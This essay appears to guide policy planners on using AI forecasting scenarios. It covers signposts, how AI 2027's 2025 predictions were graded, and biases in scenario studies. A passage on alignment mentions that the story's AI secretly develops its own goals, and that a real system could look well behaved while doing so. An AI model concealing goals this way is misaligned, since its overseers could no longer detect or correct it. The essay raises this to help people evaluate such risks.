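Evaluators may find the capability in the last row months after a company first has it. A planner should therefore treat a confirmed report as proof that time has run out, but shouldn't assume there is still time just because no report has been confirmed.

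Shared policy language is a poor signpost for coordination between governments. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. They expected fragmentation but found the bodies converging on equivalent priorities. This is useful to anyone drafting a treaty, since the parties may already agree on its aims. But governments can publish the same priorities while racing each other, so the convergence is weak evidence of whether they would follow the same limits.

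A signpost also has to appear early enough for the government to act on it. If inspectors need 24 months to begin enforcement, a signpost that appears six months before the capability is too late. The government would need to start preparing on an earlier, weaker signpost and accept that it will sometimes prepare unnecessarily.

### How AI 2027 has been graded

AI 2027 made enough dated and numerical predictions for its authors to grade it, which is unusual for a scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimated that overall quantitative progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, though individual results varied considerably.

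| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the middle of the year | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June | By October |
| How far the leader's competitors are behind | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |

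The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions concerned computing power, which grew nearly on schedule. The AI Futures Project therefore averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the predictions individually would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

In the latest grading, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75 percent. If progress continued at that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would do so more than half a year later, in early 2028.

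The rise from 65 to 75 percent doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because in August the group removed its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the SWE-bench miss. The group also grades itself, partly using its own estimates. For example, it has lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began, which makes progress since then look further behind schedule. It publishes its spreadsheet, so others can recalculate the grade.

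Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. AI 2027 also overestimated the benchmark score but was much closer on revenue. Its record on capabilities is good, particularly since its authors had to commit to a whole story in April 2025.

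### Why the grade doesn't cover the politics

AI 2027 has done worse on politics. In its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority. In August the AI Futures Project called this section "more of a miss" and said the awakening did not seem to have happened. In the quantitative grading, the largest error was the prediction of how prominent AI would become to the public. The chosen survey showed no increase, but the group believes AI is much more prominent than a year earlier and that the survey may have been a poor measure.

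Some of the political predictions that passed were easy to pass. AI 2027 placed Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. Lifland and colleagues measure the gap at about seven months in one version of the August post and about four in another, and they call the prediction basically right in both. The prediction is still useful, but it isn't a strict test because either figure counts as a match.

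The most important political choice in AI 2027 comes when OpenBrain and the government decide whether to race or slow down. Nobody can grade that yet, because the story places it later than the period the gradings cover. The accuracy of the opening does not favour either ending, because both follow from it. In the signpost calculation, the evidence is equally likely under either ending, so the planner's estimate should not change.

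Capabilities and politics also have different causes. Computing power and algorithms have improved fairly steadily for years, so forecasts that extend those trends will often be nearly right. Whether the United States makes China an offer may depend on one president, and there is no comparable trend to extend. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown, so an accurate forecast would not be evidence that governments won't slow AI down.

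Claims about alignment are similarly hard to check. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can grade a revenue prediction but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI secretly develops its own goals. A real system that did so might look well behaved until the point where the story's endings diverge.

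A planner can therefore use the grading to adjust the dates in AI 2027, but should judge its political branches on separate evidence, such as how governments have responded to incidents and whether states have kept earlier agreements.

### Faults to look for in a finished study

Scenario writers tend to favour the ending they like. They give their preferred policy competent officials, cooperative rivals and a well-timed technical breakthrough, while giving the alternatives the worst version of every problem. Readers can check for this by applying the same lucky assumptions to each policy. If a moratorium succeeds because China's leaders are frightened, the race scenario should have an ending with equally frightened leaders, who might then agree to stop racing. A fair study also includes at least one future in which the recommended policy fails. CFG's twenty options don't show such failures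 very well, because the selection rule kept only options that had done well. The scores of the rejected options would help readers see how much the rule mattered.

Vivid details make a scenario seem more probable, even though each added detail tends to make it less probable. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although the combined event can't be more likely than the break alone. If an AI scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent.

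Detail can also make a scenario look more accurate afterwards. AI 2027 described an assistant that orders a burrito on DoorDash. The AI Futures Project counted this prediction as correct, noting that OpenAI's announcement of a real agent showed it booking a trip on Expedia. That is reasonable, since the burrito was only an example of the broader prediction that agents would run errands. A reader should assign a probability to that general claim before reading the story around it. With a political scenario, the general claim might be that two rival governments accept inspections within three years, whoever the president is and whatever the treaty is called.

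Many scenarios also depend on a well-timed warning event. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a significant AI incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate safety standards. The event has to be serious enough to frighten governments but mild enough to leave them in control, and it has to come before the dangerous capability. Governments then have to draw the right lesson from it. SammyDMartin and colleagues list as an open question whether AI that is very hard to align would produce warnings at all or would fail unnoticed. The Hugging Face attack was a warning, but it did not lead to a binding law in the following weeks.

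A careful study would run each policy three times, with a warning that works, a warning that governments ignore and no warning. The loss table shows how much this can change the results. Suppose the trigger for building capacity is a visible accident instead of a test, and when the danger comes soon, there is an even chance that no accident occurs in time. The policy then does as badly as waiting half the time, so its losses in the two "soon" futures rise from 30 and 55 to 50 and 65. Its mean loss becomes 36.25, its worst case 65 and its largest regret 30, all worse than for binding early. Binding early has the lower mean if the trigger fails more than one time in twelve.
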